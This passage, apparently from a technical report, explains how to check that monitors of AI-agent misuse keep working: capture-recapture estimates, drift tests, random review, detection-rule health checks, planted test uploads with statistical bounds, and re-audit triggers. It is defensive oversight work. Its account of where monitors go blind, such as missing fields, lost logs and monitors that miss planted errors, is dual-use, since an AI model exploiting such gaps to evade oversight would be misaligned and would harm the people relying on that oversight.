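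This conclusion is still only probable, because a new version of the agent might run that command less often. *Negative controls* warns that such a control may lack specificity, because it can change for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault, and sensitivity, because two opposite biases can cancel out and leave it unchanged. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to state the suspected bias and its expected direction beforehand. Otherwise an analyst could try a dozen harmless commands and pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

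### Matching cases between two lists

Two sources provide more information if the company can tell which cases appear in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture. If one list has $n_1$ cases, the other has $n_2$ and $m$ cases are on both, the Petersen estimate of the total is

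$$\hat P = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the telemetry finds 60 cases in March, the endpoint log finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The telemetry found 24 of the endpoint log's 40 cases, so it catches about 60 percent. In April the telemetry finds 30, the endpoint log finds 40, and 12 are on both. The estimated total is still 100, but the telemetry's catch rate has fallen to 12 in 40, or about 30 percent. The endpoint log caught 40 percent of the telemetry's cases in both months. Matching the cases shows which source changed, which comparing the totals could not do.

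This depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 cases, and half are so well hidden that neither source ever finds them. If the sources catch 60 and 40 percent of the other half, the March lists will again have 60 and 40 cases with 24 in common, and the estimate will still be 100, half the actual number.

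Lists that specialise in different cases cause the opposite error. Suppose 100 cases take place in a desktop app and 100 in a browser. One list catches 80 percent of the desktop cases and 20 percent of the browser ones, and the other does the reverse. Each list has 100 cases and they share 32, which gives an estimate of about 312 when the true total is 200. Estimating each product separately gives the correct 100 for each. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes that the lists are independent only among similar cases.

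With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some dependence, but they must still assume something about the cases on no list. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note that nobody can test this assumption, and that models which fit the lists identically can give totals that differ by any amount. They say researchers should not publish an estimate if no assumption is credible. For AI misuse, the cases on no list are probably the more serious problem, because careful misusers may escape every detector, even though all the detectors can see careless ones. A company that uses this method should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

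### What drift tests can detect

Many companies check for problems using drift tests, which compare recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. These tests are easy to run on every record because nobody has to judge whether a session was misuse. They can show that the records have changed and roughly when.

An alert that the data has changed can't show why it changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where page visits by younger users suddenly drop and set off an alert. Three different causes could produce the same alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have drawn younger users away, in which case the site should retrain its model. Or someone may have changed the data format without notice, in which case engineers need to repair the pipeline.

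Drift tests also miss the changes that matter most to a misuse monitor. If a company has 10,000 AI sessions a day and a misuse rate of one in 10,000, losing every misuse record removes only about one record a day and leaves the rest unchanged. But hiring 500 people in marketing would change the mix of prompts enough to raise an alarm, even if none of them did anything wrong.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to reduce the second problem. Its method, D3M, tracks disagreement between models instead of every difference in the data, so that harmless changes raise fewer alarms. Its mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how the data changed, and the company doesn't know whether those assumptions are true.

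A small number of human judgements can replace some of those assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with a model's guesses for many more cases. In a simplified example, a monitor's error rate across 100,000 sessions is 4 percent according to the model's guesses. Reviewers check 500 of those sessions at random and find that the guesses were too low by two percentage points on average, so the corrected rate is 6 percent. The method limits the chance of a false alarm without assuming anything about the kind of shift. However, reviewers can check only sessions that left a record.

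Labels from one period are less useful in the next. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that an analyst who reuses them has to assume something stayed the same, and that different assumptions give different answers. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of abusive messages and 10 percent of harmless ones. When a tenth of messages are abusive, it flags 17 percent of all messages. A year later, it flags 24 percent.

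If the two error rates have stayed the same, the abusive share is now $(0.24 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10)$, or 20 percent. The analyst could instead assume that flagged and unflagged messages are each as likely to be abusive as before. In the first period, 47 percent of flagged messages and 2.4 percent of unflagged ones were abusive. At those rates, the abusive share is now about 13 percent. The first assumption amplifies the observed change and the second dampens it, and the analyst can't tell from the scores which is right. Wu and Resnick found that the choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

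### Correcting a fast series with a slow one

Someone who gets new labels regularly, as flu researchers did from the CDC's weekly reports, doesn't have to rely on old ones for long. Suppose a nowcast was 6 percent for a week in which the official figure later turned out to be 4 percent, so the nowcast was 1.5 times the official figure. If the nowcast is now 9 percent, dividing by 1.5 gives a corrected estimate of 6 percent. This works as long as the error changes little during the delay before official figures arrive.

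In their 2014 article in Science, Lazer's group measured how much such a correction would have helped Google Flu Trends. They compared three ways of estimating the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, on data they hadn't used to build the models:

| Method | Mean absolute error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures plus the usual seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
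| Both, with corrections for Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

Simply projecting the CDC's old figures forward would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. But Google's estimates still contained useful information, since adding them to that projection cut its error by a quarter. The estimates could be corrected because their errors were so regular.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built the correction into the model. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Its equation is

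$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{52} a_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{i=1}^{100} b_i\, s_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the logit of the official flu figure in week $t$ and $s_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of the search volume for term $i$. The first sum uses the official figures from the past 52 weeks, and the second uses this week's searches for 100 terms. Flu Trends had added its terms together and given the total one fixed weight. ARGO gives each term its own weight and recalculates all the weights every week, using only the latest 104 weeks of data.

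That leaves 153 unknown numbers to estimate from only 104 weeks of data, which makes overfitting likely. ARGO therefore adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week. An early list of terms included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", and ARGO often gave these no weight.

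The researchers tested ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only what would have been available each week. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) relative to simply repeating the last official figure, so anything above 1 is worse than doing that:

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2011–12 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
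| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 3.02 | 4.45 |
| Flu Trends plus the last three official figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Last three official figures alone | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.19 |

ARGO did best overall and in both difficult winters. A simple correction, which added Flu Trends to the last three official figures, helped during the pandemic but made the estimates worse in 2011–12 and 2012–13. Part of ARGO's advantage must come from using a year of official figures instead of three weeks.

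ARGO still made mistakes when something new happened. It underestimated flu in the first week of the 2009 outbreak, then recovered a week later by giving more weight to searches. In 2012–13 its estimate of the peak was off by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

To test how much Google Trends' unstable samples affected ARGO, the researchers also downloaded data for their search terms on 25 days in April 2015 and ran the model on each version. Its average percentage error for the 2014–15 season was 7.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the versions. An earlier method that Santillana helped develop averaged 11.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. ARGO was steadier because it also relies on official figures, which were the same in every version. A model that used only the last three official figures did not vary, but its error was 9.6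 percent.

All 25 versions came from a single month, so the test measured ARGO's resistance to unstable samples better than its resistance to a lasting change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change to Google's search engine would affect the model, but they expect the model to correct itself quickly. That is plausible because the equation directly includes last week's official figure. The search weights would adapt more slowly, since ten weeks after such a change, nine-tenths of the data used to set them would still come from before it.

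### What could serve as a reference for AI misuse

ARGO depends on an official weekly figure that covers the same illness and doesn't pass through Google. There is no equivalent figure for AI misuse, but several kinds of measurement could partly substitute for one.

Human review of randomly sampled sessions is the most direct way to tell whether misuse has changed or only the data has. Reviewers judge every session in the sample, including those the monitor didn't flag. Because misuse is rare, the sample must be large. If one session in 10,000 involves misuse, reviewers need to judge about a million sessions to find the roughly 100 cases required for an estimate accurate to within about 20 percent.

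*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reduces this cost. Every day, Pinterest samples posts to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Posts that many people saw, or that a model rates as risky, are more likely to enter the sample, which raised the share of violating posts in it 6- to 11-fold. To remove the resulting bias, Pinterest gives a post with ten times the chance of selection a tenth of the weight. An LLM then labels the sample, and experts check its work. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5 percent from one week to the next.

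When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest has the LLM relabel the same stored posts, and experts check the positive cases that most influence the estimate. Because the posts haven't changed, a consistent difference between the old and new labels means the labeller has changed. Any company that stores its samples can use this check to tell one kind of data change from a change in the world.

Even a good labeller has trouble with rare events. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its positives are false. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which has the same form as Holzwarth and colleagues' equation for marker words. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula for LLM judges. The formula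 doesn't help when the labeller flags nothing, because it subtracts the expected false positives from the share flagged, which makes the corrected rate zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

The main gap in random review is that it misses sessions under zero data retention or on a private computer. Reviewers can estimate a monitor's recall and false positive rate only for sessions that are recorded.

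Counts of confirmed cases, such as banned accounts or completed investigations, aren't independent of the monitor's flag counts, because most investigations probably start with one of its flags. If the monitor's recall halves, flags might fall from 80 to 40 and confirmed cases from 40 to 20. The ratio stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the fault. Cases that begin elsewhere are more useful. If police and banks bring a company 50 cases of fraud involving its AI, and the monitor had flagged 20 of them, it catches about 40 percent of such cases. That figure may not apply to misuse that victims never notice. User reports have a similar limit, and at Pinterest even confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured rate of violations.

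Victim surveys don't rely on data from AI companies, so they can include harm from models that leave no logs. They suit crimes such as fraud, in which victims know what happened to them but may not know that AI was involved. They can't detect cases in which someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon but never uses the weapon, because there is no victim to survey. Surveys also give imprecise estimates of rare events. If one adult in 5,000 lost money to a cloned voice last year, a survey of 20,000 people would find about four victims, and a count of four is consistent with an expected count of anywhere from about one to ten. Even in Bradshaw and Blei's large national crime survey, the estimate of sexual assaults per 1,000 people aged 18 to 20 went from 3.8 in 2016 to 8.6 in 2017. The statistics agency marked two of the survey's twelve figures for young adults as based on very few cases or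 highly uncertain.

A company watching its own recorded sessions can come closest to what the CDC provides by reviewing sessions at random. The best available check for harm to the public is probably a survey combined with cases that began outside the AI companies, though it would be slow and would miss small changes.

### Whether a reference makes the monitor redundant

If a monitor needs a trusted reference, it is sometimes better to use the reference alone. Flu Trends on its own was less accurate than old CDC figures, so anyone who wanted only the national total would have done better without it. Similarly, a company that could run daily sampling like Pinterest's would have little reason to also estimate a trend from its alerts.

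In other cases a monitor and a periodic review do different jobs. A quarterly review of random sessions may give a sound estimate of misuse, but it won't stop an agent that is deleting files today, and its sample is too small to show which team or product has the problem. Lazer's group similarly argued that search data had little room to improve on the CDC's national flu figures but could have described local outbreaks that the CDC couldn't easily track.

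A company can check whether its monitor improves estimates of the total by predicting the next reference figure twice, first from past reference figures alone and then with the monitor's output included. For Flu Trends, including the output reduced the error from 0.311 to 0.232. If the error doesn't fall, the company can still use the monitor to find individual cases, but it has no reason to report the monthly count of alerts to management.

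## Testing the whole path with planted events

A company that uses its monitor to find individual cases still needs to know what share of them the monitor catches. The company can't determine this from its alerts alone, but it can test the monitor by staging harmless "misuse" of its own. If it plants 20 events and the monitor flags 15, the monitor caught 75 percent of the planted events, regardless of what real misusers did that month.

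Security teams already do this as part of detection engineering, the practice of writing, testing and maintaining rules that raise alerts from logs. Their rules usually run in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central database for logs from across a company. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australian and American government agencies, says that only testing can give a team confidence that its systems produce the required logs, the logs reach the SIEM, and the SIEM raises the right alerts.

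The large figures on how often rules break come from companies that sell ways to find or repair broken rules. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that CardinalOps studied more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of working SIEMs and found that, on average, 13 percent could never raise an alert because of faults such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Conifers assessed 14,652 rules among its own customers and judged that 47 percent of the average organisation's rules needed attention. That figure includes duplicate rules and rules that raise too many alerts, so the share that would miss an attack is smaller.

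Picus ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems in the first half of 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that these systems logged 58 percent of the attacks on average and raised alerts for 14 percent. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, coverage was 0.58 and recall among logged attacks was about 0.24. Picus traced 41 percent of rule failures to log collection problems and 49 percent to performance problems.

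All three vendors benefit from alarming figures, their customers aren't a random sample of companies, and none of these results is specific to AI misuse. The results are still a good reason to check a rule after deploying it.

### Mapping each rule to the records it needs

The easiest check is to list what each rule depends on. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos recalls an analyst who spent hours searching a web proxy's logs for file hashes, which those logs never contain. Nobody had checked whether the logs contained what the search needed.

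Some rules already include part of this list. Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules, has one block for the log source and another for the conditions to match. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) points out that a rule with correct syntax can still fail if it names the wrong source or uses fields that a particular company doesn't collect.

For a monitor like Elastic's, which reads events from Anthropic's agents, part of the map might look like this:

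| Rule | Event it needs | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual shell command | Tool result | Command text, user, session |
| Careless approval of a risky tool | Decision to allow or refuse a tool | Tool name, decision, user |
| Expensive session | Request to the model | Cost, session |

When Anthropic stopped sending content by default, a team with this map could have seen that only the first of the three rules was at risk. The team could also have used the map to see which rules a renamed field would break.

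The map can be wrong, though, because it records what the team believes about its logs. Mitropoulos's team once took the blame for failing to detect activity at a German client that had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems. The open-source tool DeTT&CT makes these beliefs more precise, although it still relies on people's judgements. The team scores each source on five criteria: whether it covers all relevant devices, whether it contains the needed fields, whether records arrive on time, whether names and types are consistent, and how long the company keeps the records.

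A program can check some detection rules automatically. AlpenShield's *Detecting Silently Blind Security Detections* (2026) describes a system that links each rule to the tables it reads, then checks how much data those tables are receiving. If a table has stopped receiving data, the system lists every rule that can no longer work.

### Heartbeats for sources that go quiet

A heartbeat check raises an alarm when a source has sent nothing for too long. The right limit depends on the source. A busy firewall should never go three hours without sending data, but a compliance scanner may send nothing for days.

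lopes.id's *Log Health Monitoring* (2026), a security engineer's account of a working system, sets the limit from each source's own history. The system lists the gaps between records over the past 90 days, takes the 99th percentile, and multiplies it by 1.5. If 99 percent of a source's gaps last 20 hours or less, the alarm goes off after 30 hours of silence. A separate weekly job checks that the heartbeat system itself is running.

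This method can't detect a source that sends half its usual records, so for steady sources the engineer also trains a forecasting model on 90 days of hourly counts. A source is considered steady if it sent data in at least 80 percent of hours and the standard deviation of its hourly counts is no larger than their mean. Because unusual hours are common, the system alerts people only if a source's hourly count falls outside its expected range at least four times in a day or misses it by more than 200 percent.

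Whether a company counts records per laptop or per collector matters as much as the alarm threshold. Suppose 100 laptops send a total of 1,000 records an hour to one collector. An alarm that goes off below 10 records will catch only a near-total stoppage. One that goes off below 900 can detect a dozen silent laptops, but it will also go off at lunchtime, when people use their laptops less. Google Cloud's *Silent-host monitoring* describes the same trade-off, with low thresholds detecting collector outages and high ones detecting gaps further upstream.

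A source can also keep sending most of its records after one type has stopped. In the Blueprint podcast episode *Preventing Silent Failures with Nir Loya Dahan*, Dahan says that many organisations watch sources but not the types of log within them. His company, Fig, sells tools for this problem and sponsored the episode. He also describes a company where seven rules stopped working after someone changed the format of usernames, although the data kept arriving.

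A company that monitors AI agents should therefore count events separately by product, software version and event type. It should also count the records that contain the fields its rules need. Counting events with readable command text would have revealed the change to Cowork.

Slow losses are harder to detect. If a new default setting stops laptops from sending records, but reaches them one at a time over several months, a model that retrains every month on the last 90 days of data may learn to treat the decline in records as normal. Comparing the number of laptops that send records with the company's list of laptops avoids this problem, because the list doesn't depend on the logs.

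### Rules that stop firing

A team can also watch the alerts. NVISO's *Detection Engineering* presents queries for Microsoft's SIEM that count each rule's alerts over 30 days and report disabled or deleted rules. The queries also report a rule if more than 70 percent of its runs fail in a day, or at least 20 percent in a month.

These checks can miss the failures that matter most here. A rule still runs after a field it searches for is renamed, so its failure rate stays at zero. NVISO's count of alerts starts from the incidents that rules have raised, so a rule with no incidents in 30 days doesn't appear in the results. The team has to compare the results with a full list of its rules to notice that one is missing.

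Silence is informative only for rules that normally fire often. By the same calculation as the rule of three, if alerts are independent, silence becomes suspicious once about three alerts would normally have arrived. That takes about a week for a rule that averages 12 alerts a month, but three years for a rule that averages one a year. The rules for the most serious misuse are likely to fire that rarely.

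Comparing alert volume before and after a known change has the same weakness. When someone edits a rule, AlpenShield's system opens a temporary watch and then labels the rule's alert volume "collapsed", "elevated", "stable" or "low-baseline". The last label is a sensible precaution. If an edit has no effect and the rule raises four alerts across the week before and the week after it, there is a one in 16 chance that all four come in the week before.

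Teams often need such comparisons because they change their own rules and others change the data those rules depend on. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the histories of 6,859 rules in two public collections. About 56 percent had their detection logic revised at least once. For those rules, the median time to the first revision was 60 days in one collection and 148 in the other. A company that wants to know whether a vendor's update changed its alerts should avoid editing the rule behind them in the same week.

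Many edits exclude harmless activity that had been causing false alarms. Alert volume should fall after such an edit, so the drop can't show whether the exclusion also hides misuse. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exclusions build up and persist. Long and Evans found a median of 114.5 hours before a reverted change was restored. *The Exclusion Ratchet* notes that this figure leaves out every rule that nobody restored, so it isn't evidence that teams usually correct their mistakes within five days.

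### Stored samples and the live path

To find out whether a rule can still catch misuse, someone has to give it some. A test case can enter at different points, and it checks only the steps after that point:

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the rule on stored records | The rule's logic | Any fault in collecting or delivering new records |
| Send an artificial record to the collector | Also storage, processing and alerting | Any change in how the agent writes its records |
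| Have the agent perform a harmless action | Every step from the action to the alert | Faults on routes the test doesn't use |

Tests on stored samples take little effort and are easy to repeat. Elastic (2025) tests its rules on sample datasets before releasing them, and checks their syntax against several versions of its software. Stored samples also make it easy to compare monitors on identical cases. Pramod and colleagues tested 14 ways of prompting a model to act as a misuse monitor, along with two ready-made safety models. Most of the text in their benchmark came from one AI model, Gemma 4, so they also ran other models to check that the results didn't depend on using Gemma both to write the text and to monitor it.

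Some teams send artificial records to their collectors. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022) describes this approach at the American retailer Target. Each record matches a rule, and the test fails if no alert arrives within a set time. An artificial record can hide a change to the real logs, although *Synthetics* lists awareness of such changes among the benefits. If "Field X" is renamed "Field Y" in the real logs and the test keeps sending "Field X", the old rule will pass every test while missing every real event.

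GitLab (2026) rejected the idea of putting simulated logs back into its SIEM because this skips the journey from the source to the SIEM, which it considers one of the most error-prone stages. Its security team instead performs real actions, such as resetting an administrator's password, in a staging environment (a copy of the service for testing). The procedure works as follows:

1. A scheduler assigns each test a random time during the week.
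2. Before a test runs, the system registers which alerts it should cause.
3. A script performs the action, and the logs take their normal route to the SIEM.
4. When an alert arrives, the system compares its time, its rule and the account or address involved with the register. If all three match, it doesn't send the alert to the incident team.
5. If an expected alert doesn't arrive, the system notifies the engineers.

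Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Threatest* (2022) presents an open-source tool for the same kind of test, so a company doesn't have to build everything itself.

### How many events to plant

Let $d$ be the probability that the monitor catches a planted event, and let $n$ be the number of events. If the events are independent, the chance of catching them all is $d^n$. The 95 percent lower bound is the value of $d$ at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

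$$d^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A company may also want to know whether a new fault would show up. If a fault loses a share $\ell$ of records at random, the chance that it removes at least one planted event is

$$1-(1-\ell)^n.$$

| Events planted | Lower bound on $d$ if all are caught | Chance of revealing a 10% loss | Chance of revealing a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
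| 10 | 74% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 86% | 88% | 18% |
| 29 | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| 59 | 95% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 299 | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A few dozen events are enough to find a serious fault, but detecting small losses takes hundreds. The test is still useful if the monitor misses one event. If it catches 58 of 59 events instead of all 59, the lower bound on its detection rate falls from 95 to 92 percent.

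The second formula applies directly to missing records, but it applies to missing alerts only if the monitor normally catches every planted event. With a normal recall of 0.8, about six of 29 events would go unflagged even if the data path had no fault. The team should therefore check separately whether each record arrived and whether the rule flagged it.

These results also provide the missing value of $d$ for the company with 10,000 sessions and no confirmed alerts. If the monitor has caught 59 of 59 planted events, $d$ is at least 0.95, and the misuse rate is at most about $3/(10{,}000 \times 0.95)$, or 0.032 percent. This combined figure has at least 90 percent confidence, rather than 95, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that real misuse is as easy to catch as the planted kind.

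It is often doubtful that the trials are independent. One of Elastic's rules caught all 33 of the company's attempts to exploit a flaw in CUPS, a printing system. If those attempts were independent, that would give a lower bound of 91 percent on the rule's detection rate. But Elastic had developed its detections by studying that exploit in a test environment. The result is good evidence that the rule catches that attack in that environment, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a different attack on a customer's computer.

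### A monthly test of an agent monitor

Suppose a company uses a coding agent and a desktop agent from one vendor. Staff reach the coding agent through the vendor's own service or either of two clouds, and the desktop agent through an app or a browser. The company has a rule that should flag any session where an agent uploads a file of passwords to an outside server.

Each month, the company stages 12 uploads on each of these five routes. A member of staff, or a script on an ordinary work laptop, asks the agent to upload a file of made-up passwords to a server the company has rented for the purpose. The security team labels each session in a private register, with the time, account, route and a unique file name. The rule doesn't read the label, so it can't use it to treat the session differently.

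An AI agent asked to upload a file might refuse or do something else, so the company counts a session only if the file reaches its server. It repeats the request until it has 12 uploads on each route. The company confirms each upload in the server's own log, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's records.

The team spreads the sessions randomly over the month. If the logs from every route fail for two days out of 30, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 60 events falls in the gap. If only one route fails for two days, the chance is 56 percent. Running all the tests on one morning would usually miss both faults.

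One month's results might be:

| Route | Uploads | Records that arrived | Records with command text | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, vendor's service | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coding agent, first cloud | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coding agent, second cloud | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Desktop agent, app | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Desktop agent, browser | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The three faults need different repairs. In the browser, every record arrived without the text that the rule searches, as happens with Cowork's browser sessions. The company needs another source for that text, or a rule that works without it. On the second cloud, the records from 3 of the 12 tests never arrived. With so few tests, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent, but the team knows which sessions to investigate. In the desktop app, the record was complete but the rule missed it, perhaps because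 the agent used an upload command that the rule doesn't cover. An engineer can correct the rule and run it on the stored record.

After repairing the second cloud's connection, the team can check the next month's planted events. If the connection were still losing a quarter of its records, all 12 events would arrive only about 3 percent of the time.

The monitor flagged 44 of 60 events, or 73 percent, but this isn't the catch rate for ordinary use, because the company planted the same number of events on each route. If the five routes carry 50, 15, 5, 25 and 5 percent of real sessions, in the order of the table, the weighted catch rate is about 92 percent. Misusers may not choose routes in the same proportions as everyone else, so the company should also keep the results for each route. Even if the monitor flags all 12 events on a route, the lower bound on its catch rate there is only 78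 percent.

The company must also remove the tests from its misuse figures. If it normally confirms 72 cases a month, 44 planted ones would make misuse appear to rise by 61 percent.

### New misuse, special treatment and the provider's terms

Planted events resemble misuse that somebody already knows about. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether a rule labelled with an attack technique detects every meaningful way of carrying it out. A test of only one version can't show this. The government guidance recommends balancing regular tests of well-known techniques with occasional tests of new ones. GitLab turns the methods of its red team, the staff who imitate attackers, into repeatable tests. Neither practice covers a method that nobody has imagined. But many faults in the data path affect old and new methods alike, so a test of a known method can still reveal them.

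Imitations can also be too easy to catch. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector of unapproved AI agents on artificial agents that produced the expected traces without doing real work. All but one showed both telltale signals constantly, while real agents come and go. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't measure how common unapproved agents are or how often the detector would raise false alarms in a real workforce. A company can make its imitations less obvious by having agents do ordinary tasks before and after the planted action.

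A planted event may take a different path from real events, so a test can miss faults that affect only the real ones. Hutelmyer suggests tagging artificial events so that their alerts can go through a silent channel, but a fault in the normal channel would then go unnoticed. GitLab's tests run in staging, so they could miss a logging fault that affects only the live service. Google Cloud's *Verify data ingestion with test rules* describes a ready-made test for customers, in which adding a particular label to a virtual machine should trigger a rule written by Google for this purpose. This shows that a provider can support planted events, but the test would still pass if the customer's own rules had lost a field they needed.

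The best protection is to use ordinary accounts and laptops, keep the labels outside the logs, and separate test alerts from real ones as late as possible. If test alerts reach the analysts who handle real ones, the test also checks whether people respond. That takes up their time, so a company might do it for only a few events each month.

A planted event that realistically imitates misuse might also break the provider's terms, lead the provider to suspend the account, or end up in the provider's misuse statistics. The content of the planted sessions usually matters more than their number, since 60 is tiny beside the 900,000 recorded sessions in the earlier example. Uploading fake passwords to one's own server harms nobody, but a request for help with a weapon has no equally realistic harmless version. For misuse of that kind, the company should test its rule on stored samples and use a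 harmless action to check that the necessary records arrive.

The company should ask the provider for permission before it starts. It can describe the tests and agree on limits without identifying the test sessions, since a provider that knew them in advance could handle them differently, even by accident. Afterwards, the company can send a list of those sessions so that the provider can correct its counts.

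Planted events are also better for testing the data path than for testing the monitor's judgement. Sixty versions of one upload can show whether records arrive, but they cover very little of what misusers might do. To test judgement, a company needs a larger and more varied set of labelled cases, which it can run from storage. Such a set can reveal failures that a working data path would hide. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers put errors into artificial audit documents for 100 companies and gave the documents to a monitored AI system. The monitor's responses were statistically indistinguishable from its responses to the clean versions. The researchers could discover this only because they knew where the errors were.

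Planted events that should all raise alerts also cannot measure false positives. A company could plant harmless lookalikes, such as uploads of ordinary files, but it would need about 3,000 of them, with none flagged, to show that the false positive rate is below 0.001. It can learn about false positives with less effort by reviewing the flags that real sessions have already raised.

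## How long a validation result holds

If a monitor flagged 58 of 59 planted events in March, the company knows that it worked in March. By September, the vendor may have renamed a field, or staff may have moved to a version of the agent that sends less data. The March result would then not show whether the monitor still works.

### What a validation claim covers

A claim that someone can check later has to name the monitor, the form of its data, the sources of the data and the period it covers. An evaluator could write, for example, "Between 1 and 31 March, version 7 of the upload rule flagged 58 of 59 planted uploads. It read tool events with full command text from the desktop app and the vendor's own coding service."

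A validation result can stop holding if the team edits the rule, the vendor shortens the command text, or staff start to use a cloud service that the test didn't include. The period the result covers also matters, because misusers can change their methods even when nothing technical changes.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested misuse detectors on single typed requests, not longer conversations. They wrote that their findings about specialised detectors apply only to the products they tested, and called the results "just a snapshot in time" because vendors update models so often.

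*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting questions for people who use language models to judge other text, notes that users often assume a judge is valid because earlier studies tested it in other settings. One of its questions is how often users should re-evaluate the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a related shortcut, in which researchers measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for several AI models. Even moderate differences in the judge's error rates across models distorted the results, especially comparisons between models. A company that has measured its monitor's errors on one agent therefore shouldn't assume that they are the same on another.

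### Three triggers for a re-audit

A re-audit repeats the validation. A company can start one on a fixed date, after a known change upstream, or when a warning statistic crosses a limit.

Retesting on a fixed date works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, so it suits slow decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model built on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 100 patients from 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than it would have in the earlier period and raise seven more false alarms. But retesting on a fixed date can miss a fault that comes and goes. Microsoft's log losses ran from 2 September to 3 October 2024, so a customer who planted test events on 1 September and 1 December would have found no fault either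 time.

Auditing after a change finds a fault soonest, but only if the company hears of the change. It fails when the provider doesn't announce the change, as with the files missing from Copilot's audit records. It also fails when the subjects cause the change, as when writers stop using "delve", because no one announces it.

A warning statistic, such as the share of records with readable command text, can reveal changes that nobody announced. But like a drift test, it misses changes that barely affect the total, such as losing every record of a rare kind of misuse.

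Warning statistics can also raise false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way to monitor an AI judge, which is to compare its recent scores with human scores after every new observation and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. This method gave a false alarm on 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing, from 5 percent for a single test to 64 percent for 20 independent tests.

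Li's alternative uses anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the judge's score and the human one at the $i$th rescoring (on a scale from 0 to 1), and let $q_0$ be the average gap before monitoring began. The method then calculates

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + b_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\bigr),$$

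where $b_i$ depends only on earlier results. $W_n$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, each bet breaks even on average, and the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone looks. A second calculation with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge, and using both requires a higher limit.

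The method detected a real change of judge, from one Gemini model to another, in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. If the anchors don't react quickly, the main monitor may raise an alarm first and engineers may blame the product. Anchors are stored items, so they can reveal a change in the judge but not a fault in the live data.

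### How often to audit

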